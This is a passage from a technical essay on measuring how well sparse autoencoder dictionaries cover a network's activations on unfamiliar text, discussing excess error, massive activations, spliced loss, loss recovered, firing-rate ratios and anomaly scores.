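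A low reconstruction error can also be misleading, because a dictionary can easily reconstruct a network's activations when they represent little about the image. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ImageNet photographs and measured their error on unfamiliar images. They found that the features of ResNet, an older image classifier, were so specific to ImageNet that reconstruction became trivial. ResNet's activations also contain less usable information than DINOv2's about some kinds of unfamiliar image. A simple classifier recognised 29% of objects in pencil sketches from ResNet's activations, compared with 62% from DINOv2's.

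What we want to know is how much better a dictionary could have done on the same activations. A *reference dictionary* provides an estimate. It has the same size and L0 as the dictionary under test, but its training data come from the target distribution. The *excess error* is the difference between the two on held-out target text:

$$\text{excess error} = \text{FVU}_{\text{test}} - \text{FVU}_{\text{reference}}$$

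If the text is hard for any dictionary to reconstruct, both scores get worse and the difference between them stays small. Both scores use the same network and the same denominator.

The raw score can greatly understate what a dictionary misses, as it does on UN debates. The Qwen SAE explains only 0.026 less variance there than on general text. Koriagin and colleagues trained all of that SAE further on UN debates, and the result can serve as a reference dictionary. It explained 0.850 of the variance with an L0 of 50, while the original explained 0.693 with an L0 of 56. The excess error is therefore $0.307 - 0.150 = 0.157$, about six times the raw drop, which means that training on the debates removed about half of the error. Debates are probably easier than general web text for a dictionary that suits them, because they have a narrower range of subjects and styles.

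Part of the reference dictionary's advantage comes from specializing in the new distribution at the expense of other inputs, so the excess error of 0.157 can't all be attributed to missing latents. On general text, the reference dictionary's explained variance fell to 0.515, with an L0 of 81.

Training on the target text can also improve a dictionary without teaching it new features. In a test in *Domain-specific SAEs*, further training a general SAE on textbooks improved the network's predictions when it ran on the reconstructions. Yet for physics textbooks, the directions after this training were very similar to the old ones, and the examples that activated each latent most strongly hardly changed. The improvement seems to have come from many small adjustments.

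To tell these cases apart, one can look for latents in the reference dictionary that have no close counterpart in the dictionary under test. This needs a control, because two dictionaries trained on identical data also differ. In five of the networks that Delisle and Tan studied, only 47–63% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in a second dictionary trained the same way from a different random starting point. The control is to count the unmatched latents between two dictionaries trained on the original text and check whether the reference dictionary has clearly more than that.

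The reference dictionary must also be well trained. If the target collection is too small, the reference's error will be high and the excess error will look small or even negative. This problem will be common, since people often use an existing dictionary because they have little target text. A small excess error is reassuring only if training the reference on more target text no longer lowers its error.

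### The medical dictionaries

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) made a comparison of this kind on a larger scale. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 activations from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs on medical text. Across the range of L0, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance. They also left less error that a linear map of the activation could predict.

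It's unclear whether "15–20%" means percentage points or a proportion of the original score. If a Gemma Scope SAE explained 0.70 of the variance, the medical SAE would explain 0.85–0.90 if the gain is in percentage points, and about 0.81–0.84 if it is proportional. In percentage points, the excess error is 0.15–0.20, close to the 0.157 for UN debates.

The comparison is fair in size and sparsity, since O'Neill and colleagues used dictionaries of the same sizes and compared them over a range of L0. The medical SAEs were trained on 49 million tokens each, while the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on between 4 and 16 billion, at least 80 times as many, so more training can't explain the medical SAEs' lead.

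A bigger concern is that the paper describes no held-out test data. If the researchers measured explained variance on the training text, the medical SAEs had an advantage. It may not be large, because the SAEs trained on 49 million tokens, about one pass through the medical collection of roughly 50 million, and had little chance to memorise particular activations. However, exam questions often resemble one another, so a held-out set should contain whole topics or sources that the training data lack.

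The format also makes it hard to say how much of the gain comes from the medical content. About 94% of the examples come from a single set of multiple-choice questions for medical entrance exams, and O'Neill and colleagues put every example into a uniform layout so that the SAEs would not need many latents for text structure. Gemma Scope's training text probably contains little in this layout, so some of its excess error may come from the question stems and answer options and would appear with law exams as well. Training another SAE on non-medical exams in the same layout would show how much of the error comes from the format.

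O'Neill and colleagues use the version of explained variance that ignores constant errors. If Gemma Scope misses something present on every token of the medical text, such as the exam style, the metric doesn't count that error. The reported gain would then be too small.

The medical SAEs' advantage is probably real. It appears in two networks despite much shorter training, and Koriagin and colleagues found a similar one on different text with a separate test set. But its exact size is uncertain, and I wouldn't treat all of it as missing medical knowledge.

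### How an average can conceal a gap

Even a fair average says little about rare features. Suppose a dictionary loses one token in 1,000 completely, with an FVU of 1, and has an FVU of 0.2 on the rest. If all tokens contribute equally to the variance, the average is

$$0.999 \times 0.2 + 0.001 \times 1 = 0.2008$$

The extra 0.0008 would be easy to miss, since it is less than half of the 0.002 difference between the two scores for the same Qwen SAE on UN debates. To shift the average by 0.002, the dictionary would have to fail completely to reconstruct one token in 400. Real gaps are usually harder to see, because a missing feature normally makes up only part of an activation. If a missing feature raises the FVU on one token in 1,000 from 0.2 to 0.25, the average rises by 0.00005.

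The same happens with a mixture of texts. If 5% of a collection is Russian and the rest is general web text, the Qwen SAE's FVU of 0.545 on Russian raises the overall FVU only from 0.281 to about 0.294, again assuming equal variance per token.

Averages can also mislead because a few tokens dominate the variance. Many language models produce *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. They seem to help the network control which tokens it attends to, and they can be mostly independent of what the text is about. Because FVU squares errors, a dictionary that reconstructs these values accurately can score very well while reconstructing everything else poorly.

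Delisle and Tan measured this in ten language models. They calculated the *first principal component* (PC1), the single direction along which activations vary most. In the middle layers it contained 70–99.9% of the variance. If $w_1$ is its share, the total splits into two parts:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

The last term covers what Delisle and Tan call the content, meaning everything outside PC1. Their SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes and the content FVU is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the total. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this factor was about 890. The SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content variance unexplained. If the content error doubled to 66% on a new kind of text, the total explained variance would fall only to about 99.93%.

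This can also distort comparisons between kinds of text. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the effect comes from the first position, since leaving it out reduced PC1's share from 97% to 3%. Delisle and Tan cut their texts to at most 128 tokens. If all texts were that long and the content FVU were 0.2, the total FVU would be about $0.03 \times 0.2 = 0.006$. In texts of 1,024 tokens, first tokens would be an eighth as common, which would lower PC1's share to roughly 80% and raise the total FVU to 0.04, almost seven times as high, with the same content error.

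How much this matters depends on the dictionary and on how the activations were prepared. Delisle and Tan also found that in the public Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI GPT-2 dictionaries, the content FVU was typically only 2–5% higher than the total, so the Llama Scope and Gemma Scope results above are probably little affected. Their worst case was Qwen 2.5 7B. Koriagin and colleagues trained their own SAE for that model, but at a later layer, and an explained variance of 0.719 makes it unlikely that one easily reconstructed direction dominated their figures.

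The content FVU was about twice the total FVU for Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection, and about 99 times the total for Qwen Scope, a set of dictionaries for Qwen models. Removing the roughly 0.8% of activations with unusually large norms reduced Qwen Scope's ratio to about 1.03. Removing only the first token is not always enough, because the first principal component (PC1) still accounted for 99.7% of the variance in Qwen 2.5 7B after that token was removed.

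Image models can have the same problem. For DINOv2, total FVU was 0.013 and content FVU was 0.343. PC1 again accounted for almost all the variance (96%). Adding *registers*, extra tokens in which the network can store intermediate results, reduced that share to about 4% and made the two scores nearly equal.

### Statistics to report

A single FVU for the whole target collection is not enough. Each of the following numbers can expose a problem that this average may conceal, and they take little extra work apart from training the reference dictionary.

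| Statistic | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|
| FVU for each kind of text, with the target mean and matched L0 and positions | One badly covered kind of text in a mixture |
| Squared length of the average error | A missed feature that is present on every token |
| FVU outside PC1 | Errors behind massive activations |
| Excess error over a reference dictionary | Errors that training on the target text would reduce |
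| Share of tokens with an unusually high error | Rare failures |
| Average error for each word | Failures on particular names or terms |

When measuring the FVU outside PC1, it's best to calculate PC1 once, on the training text, and remove it from both the activations and the errors. Recalculating it for each kind of text would remove a different direction each time, and on some texts that direction could be the missing feature itself.

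To find rare failures, one can set an error threshold that only one training token in 1,000 exceeds, then count the target tokens above it. In the example with one lost token in 1,000, the average error rises by only 0.4%. But if all the lost tokens exceed the threshold and the rest behave like training text, the share of tokens above it doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. Tokens from the same document tend to have similar errors, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole documents.

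Sorting the errors by word helps when a gap concerns a particular name. If all the lost tokens are mentions of one drug, the average FVU for that drug's name is 1, however rare the name is. Sorting works less well for features that no particular word expresses, such as sarcasm or an attempt to deceive.

Someone still has to read the tokens with the highest errors, and many of them will be hard for any dictionary to reconstruct. Subtracting the reference dictionary's error on each token moves those tokens down the list. The tokens that remain near the top are the best candidates for a gap in the dictionary, although the same pattern can appear when the dictionary has the right latent but the encoder fails to activate it. This method will also miss features that several latents together approximate well, as partly happened with the tench.

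## Damage to the network's predictions

Squared error weights errors in all directions equally, but a network's later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Researchers therefore measure an error's effect by replacing the original activation with the reconstruction and checking how much worse the network predicts the text.

### Splicing in a reconstruction

The test runs the network twice on the same text:

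1. The first run is a normal one. At each position, the network gives every possible next token a probability. The *cross-entropy loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over positions.
2. The second run is the same up to the chosen layer. There the SAE reconstructs the activation $x$ of each token, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ replaces it.
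3. The remaining layers work from the reconstructions and produce new predictions, which give a second loss, the *spliced loss*.

The damage, in nats, is the spliced loss minus the original loss. A rise of 0.1 nats means the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 10%. Delisle and Tan measured rises of 0.08 to 0.24 nats for their SAEs on nine language models.

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that came next. The *KL divergence* compares all the probabilities before the splice, $P$, with those after it, $Q$:

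$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Suppose a network gives "Paris" a probability of 60%, "Lyon" 30% and "Nice" 10%, and the splice swaps the probabilities of "Lyon" and "Nice". If the next word is "Paris", the loss stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.22. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are Empirically Pathological*, prefers the KL divergence because it detects such changes. A reader of the post replied that some changes among the wrong answers may be noise that a dictionary doesn't need to reproduce.

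If the text followed the network's own probabilities exactly, the average rise in loss would equal the average KL divergence. On a new kind of text, the network's predictions may already be poor, so the two measures can differ. It's worth reporting both, because the loss can fall on some tokens and offset a rise on others, which can't happen with KL divergence because it is never negative.

### How loss recovered hides a doubling

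Many papers report neither the rise nor the KL divergence but a percentage called *loss recovered*. It compares the damage from the splice with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does as much harm as zeros scores 0%. The score can exceed 100%, as *C2R* (2026) notes, if the network happens to predict better from the reconstructions. Here is an invented example with two kinds of text:

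| Text | Original loss | Spliced loss | Loss with zeros | Rise | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 2.0 | 2.3 | 12.0 | 0.3 | 97% |
| Domain B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 13.0 | 0.6 | 95% |

The scores are almost the same, but the damage in domain B is twice that in domain A. The probability of the correct token typically falls by 26% in domain A and by 45% in domain B. The scores barely reflect this difference because they compare each reconstruction with zeroing the activation, which nearly destroys the network's ability to predict. Guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens gives a loss of 11.5, and zeroing gives a higher loss than that in both domains, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. If the loss with zeros in domain B were 21.0, domain B would also score 97% with the same damage.

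Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million latents recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this formula, but GPT-4's loss with the dictionary spliced in is only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. They consider the comparison with computing power more natural, but it is harder to make because it requires the losses of a series of smaller models. For a new domain, those losses would have to be measured on that domain's text.

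The rise in nats is simpler and already shows the difference between domains A and B. As with reconstruction error, checking for a gap in domain B requires a reference dictionary. If a dictionary trained on domain B has a spliced loss of 1.5, then better-suited training data would have avoided only 0.1 of the 0.6 nat rise.

### Errors that matter more than their size

Suppose a network predicts either "Paris" or "London", and its log-odds in favour of "Paris" are three times the third number in the activation. For the activation (2, 1, 1), the log-odds are 3, which gives "Paris" a probability of 95%. An error of size 1 in the first number doesn't change this probability, but an error with the same squared length that removes the third number lowers it to 50%. If "Paris" is correct, the second error raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.69.

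Delisle and Tan's SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B had near-perfect explained variance because of one dominant direction, but it still raised the loss by 0.115 nats, more than the SAEs for five of the other eight models did. When they handled this direction separately and restored it after the reconstruction, the increase fell to 0.065 nats. The same change reduced the increase by at most 11% in the other models.

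A large reconstruction error can also do little damage to the network's predictions. *End-to-end* SAEs are trained more to preserve those predictions than to reconstruct the activation. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) note in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that these SAEs generally have a high squared error and a low KL divergence.

The damage also depends on where the dictionary is spliced in, so damage at one site is a poor guide to damage at another. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly comparable FVUs for dictionaries of the residual stream and of single sublayers in Gemma 2, but the residual-stream dictionaries consistently did more damage. This is probably because a sublayer adds only a small amount to the residual stream, so even a large relative error in its output is a small error in what later layers receive.

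Within a single family of dictionaries, reconstruction error and damage to the network's predictions can be closely related. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between them when they varied the number of latents and kept L0 fixed. The relation did not hold in some cases, such as when they changed $k$ after training. It might also fail on a new kind of input, which is a good reason to measure both on the target text.

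### Are dictionary errors worse than random ones?

If a dictionary misses whole features, its errors should damage the network's predictions more than noise of the same size. Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small, using residual-stream SAEs released by Joseph Bloom. For each of 2 million tokens, Gurnee replaced the activation either with its reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the original. Depending on the layer, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

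Gurnee ruled out several simple explanations for the difference. Reconstructions tend to be slightly shorter than the original activations, but shortening the originals by the same amount had almost no effect. The difference didn't come from a few extreme tokens, and it remained when Gurnee replaced a single token's activation instead of all of them. It was no larger for rare tokens. Some tokens did badly at several layers, but they had no obvious pattern in common.

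One commenter suggested that the dictionary leaves out some features entirely, while random noise spreads so thinly over all features that it has little effect on the network. Gurnee thought something like this was probably happening. If so, the ratio would be evidence that the dictionary misses features, even on ordinary text.

But the random points may have been an unfair comparison. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and Gurnee's noise was *isotropic*, meaning equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose activations occupy only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the network ignores the rest. Then half of the noise's squared length falls in dimensions the network ignores. For small errors, the KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to the squared length, so the noise does about half as much damage as noise of the same length confined to the occupied dimensions.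 This effect alone would explain ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 only if the network ignored about 55–78% of the dimensions.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) drew random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, which puts more noise in the directions where real activations vary more. Moving an activation towards one of these changed GPT-2's output much sooner than isotropic noise did. Moving it towards another real activation changed the output sooner still, which they took as a sign that real feature directions are special.

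Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in that comparison. Moving from $x$ towards another activation $y$ adds a multiple of $y - x$, which also erases part of $x$, and an SAE's error needn't do that. They instead took the difference between two *other* activations, $y_1 - y_2$, and scaled it to the required length. With this baseline, real activations and covariance-matched random ones had nearly the same effect. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in its result about directions.

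The new baseline also removed most of Gurnee's anomaly. Reconstructions and the new random errors caused similar KL divergence on average. At layer 6 the two divergences were almost equal for SAEs with a range of L0 values, but the match varied considerably between layers.

This doesn't make the errors harmless. If features are directions, the difference between two real activations is a combination of features, some added and some removed. An SAE's error does about as much damage as such a combination, as expected if the error consists largely of missing features. An error with no missing features could do the same damage if it lay in directions where activations usually vary. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear map of the activation can predict about half of the error vector, so the errors have some structure. But comparing their damage with that of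 random noise can't show that the dictionary is missing features.

A splice can also do damage when the dictionary isn't missing a feature. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations built by adding latents together. Real activations sit on a plateau, where small changes hardly affect the output. The artificial activations lacked this plateau, even when they imitated the statistics of real latents. A reconstruction is also a sum of latents, so later layers may respond to it differently, causing some of the damage.

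### Gaps that leave the predictions intact

A dictionary could also miss a weak feature without measurably harming the prediction, because the error may be small enough to stay within the plateau. In Heimersheim and Mendel's experiments on GPT-2, the output barely changed until a random perturbation had rotated the activation by about 40 degrees.

Other features may be strong but irrelevant to the next token. When Lieberum and colleagues applied base-model dictionaries to chat responses, loss rose almost as little as with dictionaries trained on the chat model, despite the higher FVU. They speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes the strength of old features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. If they are right, the spliced loss will barely rise when a dictionary misses these new features.

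A network may also store information for later use. Splicing at every token captures some of the delayed harm from losing that information, because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, but the harm has to occur before the sample ends. Gao and colleagues used texts of 64 tokens, which are too short to show the effect of losing a contract clause that matters 2,000 tokens later. Losing an instruction to behave differently when a certain word appears would cause no damage in a text without that word.

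Averaging hides rare damage just as it hides rare reconstruction errors. If a missing feature raises the loss by 2 nats on one token in 1,000, the average loss rises by 0.002 nats, a small fraction of the rises that Delisle and Tan measured on ordinary text. Individual losses are also noisy. Lieberum and colleagues could not reliably measure how the damage changed with token position, although the pattern in reconstruction error was clear.

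A task that depends on the suspected feature gives a more sensitive test. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes one for Gemma 2 2B, in which the network must make a verb agree with a subject on the other side of a relative clause. Removing the SAE error, the part of the activation that the SAEs failed to reconstruct, completely destroyed the network's performance, and restoring a small group of latents in later layers completely repaired it. The error evidently contained something that those latents depended on. This may have been an intermediate result that the network had not yet turned into a separate feature, so even this much damage doesn't prove that the dictionary lacks a latent for a finished concept.

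The spliced loss also doesn't reveal a missing feature that several latents together approximate, because the network still receives nearly the right activation. Some interventions may not even need trained latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, dictionaries with random directions or activation patterns edited a network's behaviour as well as trained ones did.

### Long texts and benchmarks

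Bloom trained his GPT-2 dictionaries on texts of 128 tokens. When researchers ran them on 1,024-token passages of web text, the error, the L0 and the rise in loss all stayed reasonable up to about token 128 and then increased sharply, especially in the early layers. The passages came from the same kind of source as the training text and differed only in length.

Part of the explanation is probably that the dictionaries were not trained on positions beyond 128. GPT-2 adds a different vector to the initial activation at each position, so the vectors for those later positions were new to the dictionaries. This explanation fits the first dictionary well, whose input activations consist of only a token vector and a position vector. It is less convincing in later layers, where activations are about ten times as large and the position vector makes up little of them. One could test it by subtracting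 the position vector before reconstructing the activation and adding the vector back afterwards.

The researchers also gave the network two reading tests, with 1,000 questions from each. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and GPT-2 small normally gets 26.6% right. A splice in an early layer did little harm, but one in a late layer lost an appreciable share of the correct answers. The Children's Book Test gives 20 sentences of a story and asks for a missing word in the next one. GPT-2 small normally gets 41.9% right. On this test, a splice in an early layer cut accuracy almost to zero, while one in a late layer kept about two-thirds of the normal accuracy. These passages are much longer than LAMBADA's, and the early-layer dictionaries had also failed on longer passages of web text.

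The average loss did not fully predict accuracy. On some LAMBADA questions, the network switched to the correct word even though that word had become less probable, because the words previously ranked above it had lost more probability. A benchmark can reveal damage to an ability of interest, but a correct answer doesn't mean that the reconstruction preserved the original computation.

### The same dictionaries on WikiText

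Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, compared newer dictionaries on familiar and less familiar text. They trained an SAE for every layer of the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The training blend was 64% text from the Pile, 35% chat conversations and 1% material from research on misaligned models. They then tested the SAEs on 200 held-out samples of the blend and on 500 documents from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The scores are averages over all layers:

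| Model | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Training blend | 68.9 | 77.6% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WikiText | 70.5 | 75.9% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Training blend | 64.6 | 86.8% | 99.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | WikiText | 69.4 | 87.4% | 98.2% |

Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that the reconstructions preserve the networks' predictions on both kinds of text. But the unrecovered loss is higher on WikiText, rising from 1.7% to 2.5% for Llama and from 0.9% to 1.8% for Qwen. We can't convert these percentages into nats without the raw losses. For the damage to be equal on both texts, though, the gap between the original loss and the loss with zeros would have to be about a third smaller on WikiText for Llama and half as large for Qwen. That seems unlikely, so the damage probably increased.

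Qwen's explained variance rises slightly on WikiText, perhaps because almost five more latents are active per token, so reconstruction error alone would not have shown a problem. The increase in damage is weak evidence of a coverage gap, because scores vary more between layers than between texts and there is no reference dictionary to show whether WikiText is simply harder. Comparing the two texts layer by layer would at least show whether the change is consistent.

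WikiText is also an easy test, because the Pile includes Wikipedia. Upadhyaya and Sikdar then used the SAEs to look for safety-related latents on the last token of potentially harmful questions in eight languages, including Arabic and Hindi. A good score on English encyclopedia articles is weak evidence that the dictionaries cover what the networks represent on those questions. For a third network, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Upadhyaya and Sikdar used the public base-model dictionaries, relying on earlier transfer results that included the small rise in loss on chat responses.

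## Changes in how often latents fire

Latents also fire at different rates on a new kind of text, and counting how often each one fires takes a single pass through the encoder. A change in these counts is good evidence that the text differs from the training text, but much weaker evidence that the dictionary lacks something the network represents.

### Firing rates and their histogram

A latent's *firing rate*, also called its density, is the share of tokens on which its strength is above zero. Write $p_i$ for latent $i$'s rate on the training distribution and $q_i$ for its rate on the target. L0 is the sum of these rates:

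$$L0_{\text{train}} = \sum_i p_i, \qquad L0_{\text{target}} = \sum_i q_i$$

Firing rates in one dictionary differ by factors of thousands, so researchers plot a histogram of their logarithms. Gao and colleagues counted firings over 15 million tokens and found a roughly bell-shaped histogram. Larger dictionaries have lower rates, because the same number of active latents per token is spread over more latents. With 50 of 32,768 latents active per token, for example, the average rate is about 0.15%, and doubling the dictionary size halves it.

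The training method also affects how often latents fire. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports median firing rates of 0.24%, 0.43% and 1.10% for three kinds of SAE, all at an L0 of 32. To study the effect of a change of text, one should therefore keep the dictionary fixed and plot its histogram of firing rates for both texts.

The tails of the histogram provide a quick check. *Llama Scope* (2024) treats a dictionary as satisfactory when around 10% of its latents do not fire over 100,000 tokens and fewer than 2% fire on more than 10% of tokens. These are rules of thumb for training, but a large rise in either share on the target text is worth investigating.

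A histogram of firing rates can stay the same even when the rates of individual latents change a lot. For example, if a chemistry latent's rate rises from 0.01% to 1% while a cookery latent's rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the histogram is unchanged.

### Comparing the texts latent by latent

The usual remedy is a log ratio for each latent. If latent $i$ fires $a_i$ times in $N_S$ training tokens and $b_i$ times in $N_T$ target tokens, then

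$$r_i = \log_{10}\frac{(b_i + 0.5)/N_T}{(a_i + 0.5)/N_S}$$

A value of 1 means the latent fires ten times as often on the target. Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the ratio finite when one of them is zero. Here is an invented example, in which the target is a set of chemistry notes:

| Latent | Training rate | Target rate | Log ratio | Change in L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical formulas | 0.01% | 4% | +2.6 | +0.04 |
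| Sports results | 0.5% | 0.005% | −2.0 | −0.005 |
| Items in a list | 2% | 95% | +1.7 | +0.93 |
| Twenty generic latents, each | 10% | 13% | +0.1 | +0.03 |

Together these latents raise L0 by about 1.6. The latent for chemical formulas has by far the largest ratio but accounts for almost none of the rise. The twenty generic latents together contribute 0.6, but none of them would stand out in a ranking by log ratio. Sorting the latents by contribution to L0 as well as by log ratio is therefore useful.

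One latent can raise L0 by at most 1. L0 for the Qwen SAE rose from 50 on general text to 57 on Russian, so at least seven latents, and probably many more, must have fired more often on Russian.

A latent that becomes almost always active, like the one for lists, may be working properly. If a latent fires on 1% of the training text and all of that text is Russian, it should fire on nearly every token of a Russian collection. But a change in the average activation can also switch a latent on. A latent's score is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so if the average activation moves by $\delta$, the average score moves by the same weighted sum of $\delta$. This shift may keep some latents on and others off throughout the new text, whatever each token means. Reading the passages where the latent fired in the *training* text usually helps distinguish the two cases.

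Some researchers use similar comparisons to describe how two collections differ. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes the share of documents in which a latent fires in one collection and subtracts it from the share in the other. This favours common latents, whereas a ratio favours rare ones. *LatentDiff* (2026) estimates density ratios in the latent space to find the images that best distinguish two sets. Such methods can describe a difference only in terms of latents the dictionary already has, so a concept without its own latent can show up only through its effect on other latents.

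### Silent latents and sample size

The share of latents that never fire on the target is easy to misread because some latents never fire on anything. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that with identical settings the share of dead latents ranged from almost zero for GPT-2 to over 70% for AlphaFold3, a network that predicts protein structures. They traced the difference to coordinates whose average is large compared with their variation, which gives some latents permanently negative scores. Before counting silent latents on the target, one should remove those that are also silent on a large sample of training text.

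Others are silent only because the sample is small. If a latent fires on a share $p$ of tokens, independently from token to token, the chance of not seeing it in $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

If a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, a sample needs about $N = \ln(20)/p \approx 3/p$ tokens to have a 95% chance of including at least one firing. For a latent that fires once per million tokens, that is about three million tokens. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, the chance of seeing it fire is under 10%.

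A small sample can leave many latents silent even when their firing rates haven't changed. Suppose a dictionary has 30,000 latents, of which 20,000 fire once per thousand tokens, 8,000 once per hundred thousand and 2,000 once per million. If the rates are the same on the target text, about 4,750 latents, or 16%, will be silent in a sample of 100,000 tokens. With three million tokens, the number falls to about 100.

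Real samples have to be larger still, because firings cluster. If a latent fires ten times in each document where it fires at all, a rate of one firing per million tokens means one such document per ten million tokens. A sample would need about 30 million tokens to have a 95% probability of including one.

Estimating a change in a latent's firing rate takes more data than seeing it fire once. When firings are independent, the standard error of the natural logarithm of the ratio is roughly $\sqrt{1/a_i + 1/b_i}$. With 10 firings in one sample and 20 in the other, the standard error is 0.39. The logarithm of the apparent doubling is 0.69, which is less than two standard errors from zero. Among 30,000 latents, about 1,500 would fall outside a 95% interval by chance. A simple safeguard is to split held-out training text into two halves, by document, and calculate the ratios between them. Ratios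 on the target text are worth examining only if they are clearly larger than these.

If a latent passes all these checks and really is silent on the target, its concept is usually absent there, which is not a coverage gap. For example, a latent for cricket doesn't fire on chemistry notes.

A latent's failure to fire is more concerning when its concept is present in the input. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that some latents that respond to a noun stop firing when adjectives are put in front of it. In deeper layers, the share of latents lost approached a plateau of about 50%. The paper also separates lost latents whose scores fell just below the threshold from those with strongly negative scores. This distinction is useful on new text because slightly lowering the threshold would bring back latents just below it, but not those the encoder strongly suppresses.

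### When L0 is free to change

A TopK dictionary fixes L0, so some of its latents can fire more often only if others fire less often. Its constant L0 is therefore no evidence that the new text is familiar. In ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries, L0 can rise or fall.

A rise in L0 has several possible causes. The new text may contain more features per token, or activations with larger norms may push more scores over their thresholds, as happened with the chat version of Gemma 2. A missing latent can also raise L0 if several others fire in its place.

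Unfamiliar inputs do not always produce more activity. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that a language model's final-layer activations become sparser on unfamiliar inputs, with their magnitude concentrated in fewer dimensions. This result concerns the network's own coordinates rather than a dictionary's latents, but it is still a reason not to assume that L0 must rise as text becomes less familiar.

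### Good coverage or imitation

Suppose L0 rises by five on chemistry notes. If the five extra latents represent formulas, reactions, solvents, units and laboratory equipment, the dictionary covers the new text well. If they are generic latents for capital letters, technical prose, lists, numbers and foreign words, they may together be approximating one missing latent for a class of compounds. These cases can't be distinguished using L0 or average firing rates.

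Several further observations can:

| Observation | If coverage is good | If latents imitate a missing one |
|---|---|---|
| Where the latents fired in training text | On the same concepts as now | Often on unrelated concepts |
| Which latents fire together | Combinations vary with the content | The same group recurs |
| Their relative strengths | Vary from token to token | Stay in nearly fixed proportions |
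| Latents in a reference dictionary | Several, with similar roles | One latent fires where the whole group does |

A test for whether two latents fire together compares their joint firing rate with the rate expected by chance. If they fire independently on 2% and 3% of tokens, they will both fire on 0.06%. If they both fire on 1.5%, that is 25 times the chance rate. Latents for separate concepts can also exceed chance, because concepts such as formulas and units appear in the same sentences. The same pair's ratio on the training text therefore provides a baseline, and activation strengths give further evidence. A single feature pointing halfway between two latents raises and lowers both together, while two separate features normally vary independently to some extent.

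The reference dictionary gives the best evidence in the table because it could have learned the missing direction. But the single latent might be a summary of several features that always occur together in that collection, and the firing rates can't be used to tell whether it is.

Synthetic data would allow a proper test of these observations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial activations built from about 16,000 known features, with 34 active at a time on average. A researcher could remove some features from the training data, put them back in the test data, and record which latents fire more often. The researcher would then know which increases were imitation and could measure how often each observation identified them.

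### Typos, Shakespeare and the energy score

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, treat many active latents and a high reconstruction error as signs that an input is unusual. Their cleanest experiment uses a small, 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that they trained on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4. The model reads text one character at a time, so a typo does not change how the text splits into tokens. They trained ReLU SAEs on the same stories, then added typos to a growing share of the words, one typo per word, by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key or changing capitals.

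The number of different latents that fired somewhere in a story rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words. At layer 6, it was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo. This count covers the whole story, whereas L0 counts the latents that fire on each token. If typos make the tokens more varied, more latents will fire at least once even if L0 stays constant.

To combine both signs, Suresh and colleagues define an *energy score*:

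$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median squared error on the training set. The second term adds up the strengths of the active latents, giving more weight to those that rarely fired in training. With natural logarithms, a latent that fired on 0.1% of training tokens has a weight of 6.9, one that fired on 10% has a weight of 2.2, and one that fired on half has a weight of zero.

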